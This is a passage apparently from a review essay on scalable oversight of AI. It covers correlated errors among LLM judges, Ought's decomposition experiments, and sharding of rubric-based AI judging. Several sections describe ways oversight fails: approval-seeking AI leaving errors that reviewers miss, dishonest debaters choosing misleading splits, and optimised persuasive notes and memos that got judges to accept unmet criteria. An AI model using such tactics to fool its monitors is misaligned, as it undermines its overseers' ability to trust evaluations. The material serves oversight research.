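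When the error rate is close to 50%, each layer multiplies its distance from 50% by 1.5 × (1 − 2ε). Errors shrink only if this factor is greater than 1, which means ε must be below 1/6. For gates that take the majority of five, the same calculation gives a boundary of about 23%.

*On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Hajek and Weller, 1991) proves that no other design with three-input gates can do better. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output feeds only one other gate, as in a tree of questions. If its gates fail with probability 1/6 or more, its worst-case error rate approaches 50% as the number of inputs that affect the answer grows. Below 1/6, a formula can compute any yes-or-no function while keeping its error rate below a fixed level that is less than 50%.

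That positive result assumes that every gate fails with exactly the same known probability. If gates may also fail less often, the best guarantee that Hajek and Weller cite covers failure rates up to about 8.4%. Von Neumann's proof covered rates up to 0.73%. Evans and Pippenger (1998), whose paper has the same title as Hajek and Weller's, put the threshold at about 8.9% for two-input gates that output "no" only when both inputs are "yes".

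*Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) explains a related limit in terms of information. A gate that fails with probability ε passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information that reaches it about any one input. At a 10% failure rate this is 64%, so at most 11% is left after five gates in a row. Sending the information along several paths can make up for the loss, but this takes a deeper circuit. A circuit with a very large number of inputs, built from three-input gates that fail 10% of the time, must be at least 1.7 times as deep as one without failures.

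Correction can also require a lot of repeated work. Each stage needs three separate copies of everything below it, so with one stage after each of ten levels, the lowest level has to run 59,049 times. A reviewer who only counts verdicts will fail far less often than one time in six, and software can remove that risk. Where people or models combine the answers by judgment, independence of their errors is the harder condition to meet.

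### Pieces that the judge usually gets wrong

A judge with an average error rate of 1% may err 1% of the time on every step, or may always err on the same 1% of steps and never on the rest. Taking a majority vote over the judge's repeated judgments fixes the first kind of error but not the second. In a calculation of 1,024 steps, the second kind would leave about ten wrong verdicts no matter how many times the judge rechecked each step.

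Voting makes errors more likely if the judge is wrong more often than right. If each vote on a piece has a 40% chance of being right, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the chance of a correct verdict to 16%, and a lead of eight reduces it to under 4%. With more than two possible answers, voting helps only if the judge gives the correct answer more often than any other.

Judging each piece twice can show whether the judge tends to get the same ones wrong, which an average error rate cannot show. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues collected two sets of answers for 10,000 sampled moves and found no move that was wrong in both. An overseer could do the same with pieces whose correct answers are known. The result may still be too optimistic for work by an AI system that has learned to win approval. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such a system's remaining errors will tend to be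 those that reviewers usually miss. A dishonest debater could also split the question in ways that lead to pieces the judge finds hard.

### Judges that are wrong together

Using several different judges should help if they have different weaknesses. Aksu calculates how much help to expect from the correlation *r* between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err on the same items. A panel of *n* judges then has an effective size of

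*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

A panel's effective size is the number of independent judges whose share of correct votes would vary as much from item to item as the panel's does. As the panel grows, its effective size approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between judges. With a correlation of 0.1, even 1,000 judges have an effective size of only about ten.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of hundreds of language models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, covering 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even those with different designs and from different companies.

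Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors weaken a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best single member, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Better weighting of the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

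Some of these errors may be differences of interpretation, because Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many sentences on which those people disagreed. But the panel's effective size was also about two on another task, choosing the better of two responses, where its accuracy was much higher.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each model chose the better response 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three models together provided as much information as about 1.4 independent judges.

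Adding weaker judges can make a panel more independent, but this only helps if they are accurate enough. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small open models whose errors were quite different, and the effective size rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, better than the six frontier models together (90%) but worse than the three best (93.3%). On a harder set of safety questions, the mixed panel scored 71%, compared with 68% for those three.

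A majority vote can be wrong even when some of the models voting are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the legal questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

A model's consistency also does not reliably reveal a shared error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When two models from different companies chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. There were very few shared errors, so this result is only suggestive, but it fits the larger studies.

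### Evidence that rests on the same assumption

The errors discussed so far are wrong verdicts on individual pieces. Bowkis and colleagues also worry that pieces may mislead when combined even if each is correct within its stated uncertainty, as with the ten papers that share an assumption.

Suppose each of ten papers has a 20% chance of being misleading. A reviewer will accept the conclusion if at least one paper is sound, and believes that all ten are. Only reversing all ten answers would change the verdict, so ρ is 1, and the bound for ρ-stable splits gives a cautious upper limit of 20% on the probability that the verdict is wrong. This limit holds however the papers are related, but it is no lower than it would be for one paper. To justify a lower figure, the reviewer needs evidence about how the papers are related.

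Bowkis and colleagues name several sources of shared uncertainty. Research agents may have the same weights and training data, human reviewers may have the same biases, and papers may rely on the same methods and concepts. Some of these links are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique to examine a model's internals. Others are hard to detect even in principle by comparing papers two at a time, because three or more papers can be related even when no two of them are. For example, if two fair coins are flipped and a third is set to heads when they match and tails when they don't, any two of the three look independent, but any two determine the third.

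The links between papers can also change suddenly. For example, many papers may assume that an AI agent cannot manipulate its own training. If a new agent learns to do so, those papers' conclusions may all fail at once, even though earlier agents gave no sign that the papers were linked.

Relying on fewer papers makes the links easier to understand, but then the reviewer has to trust whoever selected the papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could instead produce a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of research. Another agent would test these studies by using them to predict the original papers' conclusions. Bowkis and colleagues also point to Bayesian belief networks, which engineers have proposed for safety arguments. These diagrams show how the probability of each claim depends on others, but they can account for a shared assumption only if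 somebody has identified it.

### Judges who see only the previous verdict

Organisations often check judges by adding a second layer that reviews the first, and perhaps a third that reviews the second. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) prove that extra layers cannot recover missing information if each layer sees only what the previous one passes on. Two situations that look identical to one layer therefore look identical to every later layer.

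Suppose a model describes the findings of a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto, which may be real or invented. If the text is the same in both cases and the first judge has no time to look the study up, the judge's report cannot depend on whether the study exists. Supervisors who read only that report cannot tell either, no matter how many there are.

The result concerns only the information a judge receives, so a more capable second judge may still notice a contradiction that the first one missed if the first judge passes on the full text. It does not apply to a judge who goes back to the original work or receives other evidence, such as a record of the documents the model retrieved. In a tree of questions, a reviewer near the top who reads only summaries can therefore find conflicts between them, but not a flaw that all of them leave out.

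Mason and Anand tested one source of extra evidence, a model's uncertainty about each next word as it wrote. They asked four small models 200 questions, half of which had no correct answer, and used different signals to choose which answers to check. Without any checks, 75.8% of responses were acceptable, meaning the model answered correctly or declined to answer an impossible question. Checking the longest 30% of responses raised this to 87.6%, while using the models' uncertainty to choose which 30% to check raised it to 90.2%.

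The models invented references more confidently than they recalled real ones, so the uncertainty signal was misleading for citations. For questions about citations, Mason and Anand therefore looked up whether the sources existed, which raised the overall figure to 91.8%.

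## What happens when each person sees only one piece

The theory so far assumes that each judge has the information needed to decide their piece. Experiments with people test this assumption by giving each worker a few minutes or a few hundred characters, without showing them the rest of the problem. Anything they need to know about the wider problem has to be written down for them, like the certificates that let a node check a property of a network it cannot see.

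### Programming in relay

In late 2018, Ought had programmers work in ten-minute shifts on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually need a computer program to solve. One puzzle asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first programmer left notes and code in shared documents, and the next, who had not seen any of it before, continued from there. Nobody told the programmers how to split the work.

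Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 problems. They worked for about 47 hours in total and solved four problems. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and players spent an average of 70 minutes in total on each, so many chains ended too early to have a fair chance of success. Ought adds that some players could not have solved these puzzles on their own either.

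Reading took up much of the time. One player sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and needed the whole shift to read it. The same player made the most progress when the task in the notes was self-contained, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which can be requested in one line. When the notes are nearly as long as the work, splitting the work saves almost nothing, just as in a network whose certificates must contain the whole map.

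The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on one problem and never found a one-line bug in the code. Failing to locate a bad piece is a separate problem from lacking context. Ought suggests having players write tests for each subproblem, so a later player can check one part without searching the whole program.

### Trees of questions

Ought also ran experiments in which each participant saw one question at a time and could answer it or ask subquestions, which went to other people. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten mostly worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, usually with 90 seconds per turn.

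Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought was confident that they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It also concluded that the time limit made people frantic and that it would be better to limit message length, for example to 400 characters. That is ample room for the two numbers that certify a spanning tree, but there is no known method for writing a 400-character note that lets a reader judge the tone of a passage they haven't seen.

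In March 2019, Ought stopped splitting tasks and began splitting the evaluation of finished answers, according to its *What we do and why* (2019). Producing answers to interesting questions had required extremely large trees of subtasks, and checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review gave different answers. One expert was honest and the other was trying to mislead the judge, though neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts gave competing answers to each question, and a different judge chose between those answers in the same way.

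Ought had not shown that this approach worked reliably. If each judge asks six questions, two levels produce 42 subquestions. In one tree of that size, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict. Ought then had the experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest. This makes the game much more like debate, and it works only if the honest expert knows which branch contains the lie.

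The other difficulty was finding good questions. Ought had expected strategies to emerge as people played, but many of the ones that emerged were too specific to album reviews. A good split may exist without anyone thinking of it. One proposed strategy was to ask the experts which procedure the judge should use, which would let the experts, who already know the answer, choose the split.

### Judging one step of an argument

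In an experiment that Ought (2020) published the following January, an expert split the judgment so that judges no longer had to. The expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then backed the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with short quotes. A second expert added quotes that counted against each step.

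The judges never saw the review. Each estimated either how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true, or how likely one subclaim was given the quotes. The inference from the subclaims to the claim was therefore judged as a separate piece. The combining rule was "all must be true", so the claim was rejected if the judges found even one step invalid.

Ought analysed 2,722 judgments of 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims, with at least four people judging each step.

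| What the judges were given | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | All claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotes, one step per judge | 91% | 42% | 69% |

With the full arguments, 24 of the 25 false claims were rejected, but so were 14 of the 24 true ones. The 100% in the first row comes from only two accepted claims.

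These figures are fragile because Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data. Under the best cut-off for full arguments, an argument failed if any judge gave any step less than about a 23% chance, so the most sceptical judge in effect decided. When Ought used the median judgment and required 75%, accuracy fell to 55%. Different judges often gave the same step very different probabilities, although no argument had more than about five steps.

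Longer valid arguments would pass even less often. The full arguments averaged 4.2 steps, and accepting 42% of true claims is about what one would expect if each valid step passed 81% of the time, independently of the others. At that rate, a valid 20-step argument would pass less than 2% of the time.

Ought studied nine false claims that passed under a less strict cut-off. In eight of them, judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, so the inference was false, and the judges missed this. The opposing expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotes, and no sentence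 in the review stated the flaw.

Other errors came from missing context. Two quotes called a film's activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which seemed to support the claim that they were in high school. The full review made clear that they were older, but the clues were scattered through perhaps 5,000 characters of text, and the opposing expert had only 200 characters to use. True claims failed for a similar reason when a reviewer conveyed an opinion through a whole paragraph rather than in any single sentence. Judging claims that depend on scattered evidence may require long notes, however skilled the judge is.

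The experiment did not establish that two levels of splitting work better than one. Ought's staff chose claims that suited short arguments and wrote the arguments themselves, so the results may not apply to other claims. Ought ended this line of experiments around the end of 2019, before testing remedies such as letting the opposing expert write objections in their own words.

### What gets lost between levels

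In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels, a task that a simple program could split. The program cut each novel into passages, and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book. People trained it by writing summaries and choosing the better of two, usually without having read the book. Having them read each book first would have made each data point more than 50 times as expensive.

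About 5% of the book summaries matched the quality of human-written ones. The summaries included important events but often left out important details or missed the broader context. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* mentions Laura's breast cancer without explaining who Laura is. Another begins with the 2008 election and omits the childhood and marriage that a human summary describes.

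For context, the program showed the model its summaries of earlier parts of the book, but nothing from later parts. A person comparing two summaries of chapter 2 therefore cannot know that a minor detail will matter in chapter 40, and once a summary drops that detail, no higher-level summary can recover it. The training did not correct for this, because the reward for each summary depended only on that summary.

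Errors at the bottom also affected the levels above. As the model changed, its higher levels received summaries unlike those they had trained on. Wu and colleagues did not measure this effect systematically, but found that further training on the original passages generally improved the summaries one level up.

### A split that leaves out the question

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had an AI model do the splitting. More than 420 people took part. For each of 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, the model wrote about nine subtasks, answered them, and gave people the ones it was least sure of. It then combined all the answers. Participants could see the full list of subtasks, so the experiment tested the splits more than the effect of seeing only one piece.

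Accuracy was 10 percentage points higher than for people answering unaided on questions that required searching for facts, 18 points higher on very hard academic questions and 25 points higher on questions about long passages. But only 0.5% of the subtasks about long passages went to a person, so human judgment probably contributed little to the 25-point gain. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy was almost 42 points lower. All these figures are rough because so few questions were spread over eight datasets.

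On three datasets about detecting deception, splitting made no difference. Given a conversation about gardening, the model wrote subtasks about the gardening advice and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. People could have answered every subtask correctly without learning anything about the original question. The split was not exact, so better judges would not have helped. Before anyone starts work, an overseer can check for this fault by asking whether any set of answers to the subtasks would settle the original question.

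One result favours splitting the question into subtasks. People who saw the model's two most likely answers to the whole question became significantly more accurate only where the model was right, which suggests they relied on it too much. People who worked on subtasks did not show this pattern.

### Whether people can split hard problems at all

Some alignment researchers think these disappointing results were predictable. They argue that companies have strong reasons to divide intellectual work cleanly but rarely manage to. A business owner and a lawyer will usually write a worse contract together than an owner who also knows the law. Engineers have to keep explaining their work to each other because the best solution to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, which someone who knows only about the laser won't think of. Some work does split well, as on assembly lines, but a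 plan for aligning AI could fail if just one essential problem can't be split.

Defenders reply that small groups of unaided volunteers are a poor test. Before the first relay game, one of them predicted that a hard puzzle would take more than 250 hours of combined work in ten-minute shifts. Iterated amplification relies on much larger trees. With two subquestions per question, 100 rounds of training would approximate a tree of about 2^100 workers. These workers would also be copies of one model, with fewer competing interests than employees have. Developers would have to teach it a complicated working method only once.

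The critics accept the last point but doubt that the other differences are enough. Startups of about 20 people who share a goal still have trouble coordinating, and organisations seem to get worse at it as they grow. Even if all the workers are honest, a huge tree might also favour messages that are persuasive rather than true, since workers pass up whatever strikes them as most important.

The replies explain how the experiments could have failed even if splitting works at scale, but they are not evidence that it does. The objection is more serious for amplification, where the coordinator has to find the splits, than for debate, where an AI system that knows the answer can supply them. But Ought's judges received ready-made splits of film reviews and still lacked context and disagreed about individual steps.

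Splitting has worked on a very large scale where a program can check how the pieces fit together. One example is Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which dozens of AI agents wrote in Lean. A judge reading a few quotes from a film review has no such program to check whether they leave out something important.

### When several small checks beat one large one

Even with a good split, a reviewer with limited time has to decide whether to make several small checks or one check of the whole. Zhang and colleagues model the chance *c* that a person carries out a check correctly as

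*c* = *f*(*e*, ξ) × exp(−ℓ / *r*(ξ)).

Here *e* is the effort the person spends on the check and ξ is their expertise, including their access to tools. The load ℓ is how much they have to read and keep in mind. The factor *f* is at most 1 and never falls as effort or expertise increases. Greater expertise can also raise *r*, which makes the same load less of a problem.

Dividing a fixed amount of effort among several checks leaves less effort for each one and gives a true claim more chances to fail. But it also lightens the load of each check and requires a false claim to pass all of them. The small checks are more likely to all be free of mistakes than the large one is only if their loads add up to less than the large check's load, by enough to make up for the reduced effort per check.

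Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. The reviewer can multiply the matrices directly. Or they can pick a random list of zeros and ones, apply the two original matrices to it in turn, and see whether the claimed product gives the same result. The random check takes much less arithmetic, and a wrong product fails it at least half the time. The reviewer wants to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90%.

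| Method, with the same total effort | Wrong product accepted, at most | Correct product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| One direct multiplication, with half the assumed load | 3.4% | 96.6% |

A reviewer who multiplied directly and made no mistakes would catch every error. Under the model, though, the reviewer has a 6.2% chance of making a mistake, and in the worst case every mistake leads to accepting a wrong product. The reviewer carries out each random check correctly about 99% of the time, so only the five random checks meet both targets.

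The last row shows why expertise can remove this advantage. In the formula, doubling *r* has the same effect on direct multiplication as halving its load. A reviewer with that much more expertise can therefore meet both targets by checking the whole product at once, and is guaranteed to accept a correct product more often than the reviewer in the second row.

Small checks also have to be good at exposing errors. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements, and an organiser checks random ones with 90% accuracy. To reduce the chance of accepting a schedule that breaks one requirement to 5%, the organiser must require it to pass more than 300 checks. In the worst case, a schedule that meets every requirement has almost no chance of passing that many checks, because a single mistake by the organiser could cause a rejection.

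The loads and accuracies in these examples are assumed, and Zhang and colleagues have not tested the model on people. They propose an experiment with three groups of similar expertise and the same total time. One group would check a claim as a whole, another would check pieces of it using a fixed set of evidence, and the third would check pieces and ask for evidence as it went. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of splitting, which none of the experiments above measured with equal time for whole and split checking.

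## What happens when an AI judge gets fewer decisions at a time

Zhang and colleagues propose comparing people's checks of whole work with their checks of the same work in pieces, using equal resources. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) have already tried this comparison with AI judges in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*. They gave language models long lists of criteria to grade and varied the number of verdicts each model call had to return, which is the call's **decision load**. Sharding means dividing the list among several calls.

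### Four ways to review the same list

Suppose a piece of work has 120 criteria, and the designer can pay for four calls of ordinary size. Akinwande and colleagues define four arrangements, which look like this in the example:

| Arrangement | Calls | Verdicts per call | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | 120 | 1 unit |
| One call with the full budget | 1 | 120 | 4 units |
| Repeated whole reviews, combined criterion by criterion | 4 | 120 | 4 units |
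| Divided list | 4 | 30 | 4 units |

The full-budget call and the divided list have the same total budget and the same budget per verdict. They differ only in decision load, so a gap between their results reflects load rather than extra computation. The repeated reviews show what more opinions add when the work is undivided.

In the grading experiments, the budgets matched less closely than this. The full-budget call was limited to 8,000 output tokens, while judging a list of 116 criteria one at a time allowed 116 calls of up to 1,500 output tokens each. The output limit probably mattered little, because a yes-or-no verdict is short and raising the limit alone hardly changed the results. But each of the 116 calls also reread the whole submission, so the divided judge processed far more text in total.

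### Agreement with experts on research replications

The main experiment used PaperBench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to replicate published AI research and experts decide whether each submission meets a long list of criteria. Akinwande and colleagues measured how well a judge agreed with the experts by **Cohen's kappa**, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

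If the judge and the expert each mark half the criteria as met, they will agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.8. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

The next table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest judge in the study, on one submission. Here the divided judge decided one criterion per call.

| Criteria on the list | Divided list | One call | One call, full budget |
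|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.748 | 0.631 | 0.708 |
| 16 | 0.731 | 0.671 | 0.691 |
| 32 | 0.757 | 0.569 | 0.636 |
| 64 | 0.746 | 0.599 | 0.632 |
| 116 | 0.789 | 0.604 | 0.598 |

If half the criteria are met, the gap in the last row is roughly the difference between agreeing with the experts on 89% and 80% of criteria. Extra budget did not improve the single call's results at that length.

The ordinary single call already scored only 0.631 with eight criteria. The full-budget call gives clearer evidence that longer lists reduce agreement, which fell from 0.708 to 0.598 as criteria were added.

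A better-organised single call can help when the list of criteria is short. Akinwande and colleagues had the judge fill in a single table with a supporting quote and a verdict for each criterion. With 16 criteria, this did about as well as dividing the list into groups of four. With 116, the table scored 0.570, below an ordinary single call (0.619) and far below the divided list (0.743).

Dividing the list also made up for some differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.75 this way, while the stronger Opus 4.6 reached 0.68 in an ordinary single call and 0.75 with the full budget.

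These figures come from one submission. On another, with 174 criteria, dividing the judgment raised Sonnet 4.6's kappa from 0.025 in the full-budget call to 0.165. Even then, it agreed with the experts only slightly more often than expected by chance.

### The smallest pieces are not the best

On the submission with 116 criteria, Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate when it judged the criteria in groups of 32 (kappa 0.86) than when it judged one per call (0.73) or all of them in a single call (0.70). Groups of 32 required only four calls, so the model processed about 50,000 tokens, compared with 1.16 million for one criterion per call.

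The 0.86 figure may be partly luck, because Sonnet 4.6's score for judging this list in one call ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 across runs. Still, it is no reason to pay 23 times as much to judge the criteria one at a time.

It is less clear why judges did worse with one criterion at a time. Seeing related criteria together may help a judge work out what each one means. Too large a thinking budget can also cause errors. In an artificial test with multiplication problems, judges raised more false alarms when they had a large budget and only a few answers to check.

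### Law and medicine

The legal experiment used work that lawyers had graded against professional criteria. Every call included the full source contract, and the contracts had a median length of 34,000 tokens. As the number of criteria per call rose from four to 20, Opus 4.8's agreement with the lawyers fell from 0.672 to 0.538.

On the complete lists, groups of four gave a kappa of 0.655, compared with 0.612 for a single call and 0.628 for a single call with the full budget. The gain of 0.027 over the full-budget call is small, and its 95% confidence interval, 0.002 to 0.052, is based on only 13 legal tasks. For the weaker Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, the gains over the full-budget call were similar or larger, but their confidence intervals included zero.

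In the medical experiment, the judge answered 22 standard questions about possible bias in a clinical trial. Splitting the questions across calls helped Haiku 4.5, whose agreement with experts rose from 0.340 to 0.416 with one question per call. It did not help the stronger models. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.470 with all 22 questions in one call and 0.435 to 0.467 with smaller groups, while Opus 4.8 went from 0.405 to between 0.372 and 0.422.

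Dividing the work also helped little when each item was easy to check or stood on its own. Opus 4.8 judged as many as 64 software patches in one call without losing accuracy, and splitting them up made its judgments slightly worse. Models that checked 30 simple biographical facts at a time did not clearly benefit from smaller groups.

These results do not settle whether models released since Opus 4.8 would benefit from division. In law and medicine, stronger models gained less from it than weaker ones did. But on the research replications, the gain over a full-budget call was 0.04 for Opus 4.6 and 0.14 for the later Opus 4.8.

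Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) provide the closest independent check in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, though their study was designed to compare different kinds of judges and isn't a replication. They ran three inexpensive language models on nine sets of human-graded work, both with one criterion per call and with the whole list at once. Accuracy differed significantly between the two arrangements in only four of the 27 combinations of judge and dataset. Some of the lists had only three, seven or nine criteria, so a load effect could still appear on longer lists. The models also tended to make the same mistakes as one another in both arrangements.

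### A model of limited attention

Akinwande and colleagues interpret their results with a formula for the chance that a call catches a criterion the work fails to meet:

*v* × *g*(*b*/*n*) × *h*(*n*).

Here *v* is the chance that the evidence can expose the failure, *b* is the call's budget and *n* is its decision load. The factor *g* rises with the budget per decision. The factor *h* stays close to 1 while the load is within the judge's capacity, then falls. Splitting a list while keeping the budget per decision fixed raises *h* and leaves *g* unchanged, while giving one call more budget raises only *g*. Neither change helps if the evidence cannot expose the failure.

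On the multiplication test, the product of a budget factor and a load factor explained 91% of the variation in agreement. But when the judge was told to work through the problems one at a time and had enough room to do so, agreement was perfect at every length, so even long lists did not need to be divided.

Akinwande and colleagues also asked Sonnet 4.6 which criteria it had checked. When it judged the whole list at once, it reported checking only 16% of the criteria on one submission and 27% on another. This fits the idea that an overloaded judge guesses, but the evidence depends on the model's own account. On the submission with 116 criteria, the model reported checking all of them, although dividing the list improved its accuracy there too.

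### Choosing the presentation that works best

A dishonest author can exploit criteria that the judge doesn't check. Akinwande and colleagues had a model write eight versions of a note arguing that a submission met every criterion, then chose the version that led the judge to accept the most criteria. They left the submission itself unchanged and counted how many of the accepted criteria experts had marked as unmet.

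On the submission where division helped most, Opus 4.8 accepted 8% of the unmet criteria in a single call after reading one note, and 30.3% after reading the most effective of the eight notes. When the list was divided, it accepted 4.2%. On the other three submissions, division reduced acceptance by an average of only about three percentage points, and on one of them the divided judge still accepted 36% of unmet criteria.

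A similar attack on code review raised the share of defective patches that a model approved from 12% to 44%. Dividing the review did not reliably protect against the attack, because the judge could already assess each patch on its own.

Splitting the list of criteria is also a weak defence against an argument that makes an individual criterion look satisfied. In the legal experiment, a persuasive memo raised the share of unmet criteria that Opus 4.8 accepted from 33% to 51%. Splitting the list lowered that share only to 40%, even though Akinwande and colleagues had chosen each memo for its effect on the judge that saw the whole list.

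Adding a critic to argue that each criterion was unmet improved soundness, reducing the judge's acceptance of unmet criteria to 16%. But it reduced completeness, because the judge rejected 26% of the criteria that the work did meet, compared with 6% for the divided list without a critic. The judge's overall agreement with the lawyers was also slightly lower.

The attacker could also revise its memo after learning which criteria the judge still rejected. Over five rounds, the divided judge accepted 55% of unmet criteria at least once, about the same as the undivided judge's 52%. With the critic, the figure was 39%.

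### Dividing a list is not splitting a hard judgment

In these experiments, the AI judge could read the whole submission or contract on every call, while the people in Ought's experiments often had to judge a claim from a few quotes. The AI experiments therefore avoided the problem of missing context. They also avoided having to find a good split, since experts had already written the criteria.

The results support asking a judge for fewer verdicts at a time. They provide much less evidence on whether one difficult verdict can be built from easier ones.

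Akinwande and colleagues tested that separately. A model broke each criterion into two to four smaller checks, and other calls judged these with access to the full evidence. A final call turned the answers into a verdict on the criterion without rereading the evidence. On the submission with 116 criteria, this raised Sonnet 4.6's kappa from 0.74 to 0.86 but made almost no difference to Opus 4.8. Splitting the criteria lowered agreement in seven of the 11 combinations of model and dataset, including by 0.15 for Opus 4.8 on the legal work and by 0.17 for Sonnet 4.6 on the clinical trials.

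Correct answers to these smaller checks were not guaranteed to settle whether the criterion was met. If the checks left out something important, the final call could not detect the omission. On the clinical questions, splitting also made models less likely to answer that a report contained too little information, which was sometimes the correct answer.

Other additions to the review had smaller effects. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments, the method that let MAKER complete a million moves, raised Sonnet 4.6's kappa by only 0.01 when the list was already divided.

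### Answers that depend on their subquestions

Earlier work at Anthropic found that splitting up a model's reasoning can make its answer easier to audit even when it makes the answer less accurate. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues used a model from the Claude 1.3 generation to answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions. One was whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model split this into questions about Scooby's breed, the size of a Great Dane and the size of a pouch, answered each in a separate context, and used the results to choose an answer.

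Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. This matters for oversight because a person who checks the written steps learns little about an answer that did not depend on them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether the answer depended on the reasoning by inserting mistakes into the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changed. They also added misleading cues to the prompt, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, and measured how much accuracy fell.

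| Method | Correct answers | Answers that changed after mistakes were inserted | Fall in accuracy from misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 11.3 points |
| Subquestions, all in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 16.0 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 3.6 points |

Writing subquestions barely reduced accuracy when the model could still see everything. Most of the loss came from answering them in separate contexts, which was also what protected the model from misleading cues. A subquestion about the size of a pouch leaves out which answer the user prefers, but it may also leave out information the model needs.

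The experiment is dated because its model is several generations old. It also measured faithfulness only by how particular changes to the text affected the answer. If an answer changes when a mistake is inserted, it depends at least partly on the reasoning, but other influences may remain hidden.

### Listing the evidence on both sides

More recently, *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) found that a model can get the pieces right and still combine them badly. The study tested fact-checking judges that could call a claim supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. For example, the evidence on the claim that face masks cause hypoxia might refute it for healthy people but add a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95s for long periods. The benchmark's label for this claim was "conflicting", but a panel of three models called it refuted with high confidence.

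On 150 claims with that label, four models from 2026 chose "supported" or "refuted" 21% to 48% of the time, even though the instructions described conflicting evidence in detail, gave examples and told them not to reduce it to one side.

Xu then split the task in two. The model first listed the evidence for and against each claim. A fresh call then gave the verdict, using these lists and the original evidence. This corrected 24 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 44 errors of this kind, 20 of Claude Sonnet 5's 45, 30 of gpt-oss-120b's 72 and 14 of Mistral Small 4's 32. Some new errors of the same kind appeared, and Mistral Small 4 did no better overall.

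After listing the evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra chose one side without justification 17 fewer times, but it wrongly labelled 11 more one-sided claims as conflicting. In 18 of its 27 remaining errors on the conflicting claims, its lists contained evidence against the side it chose.

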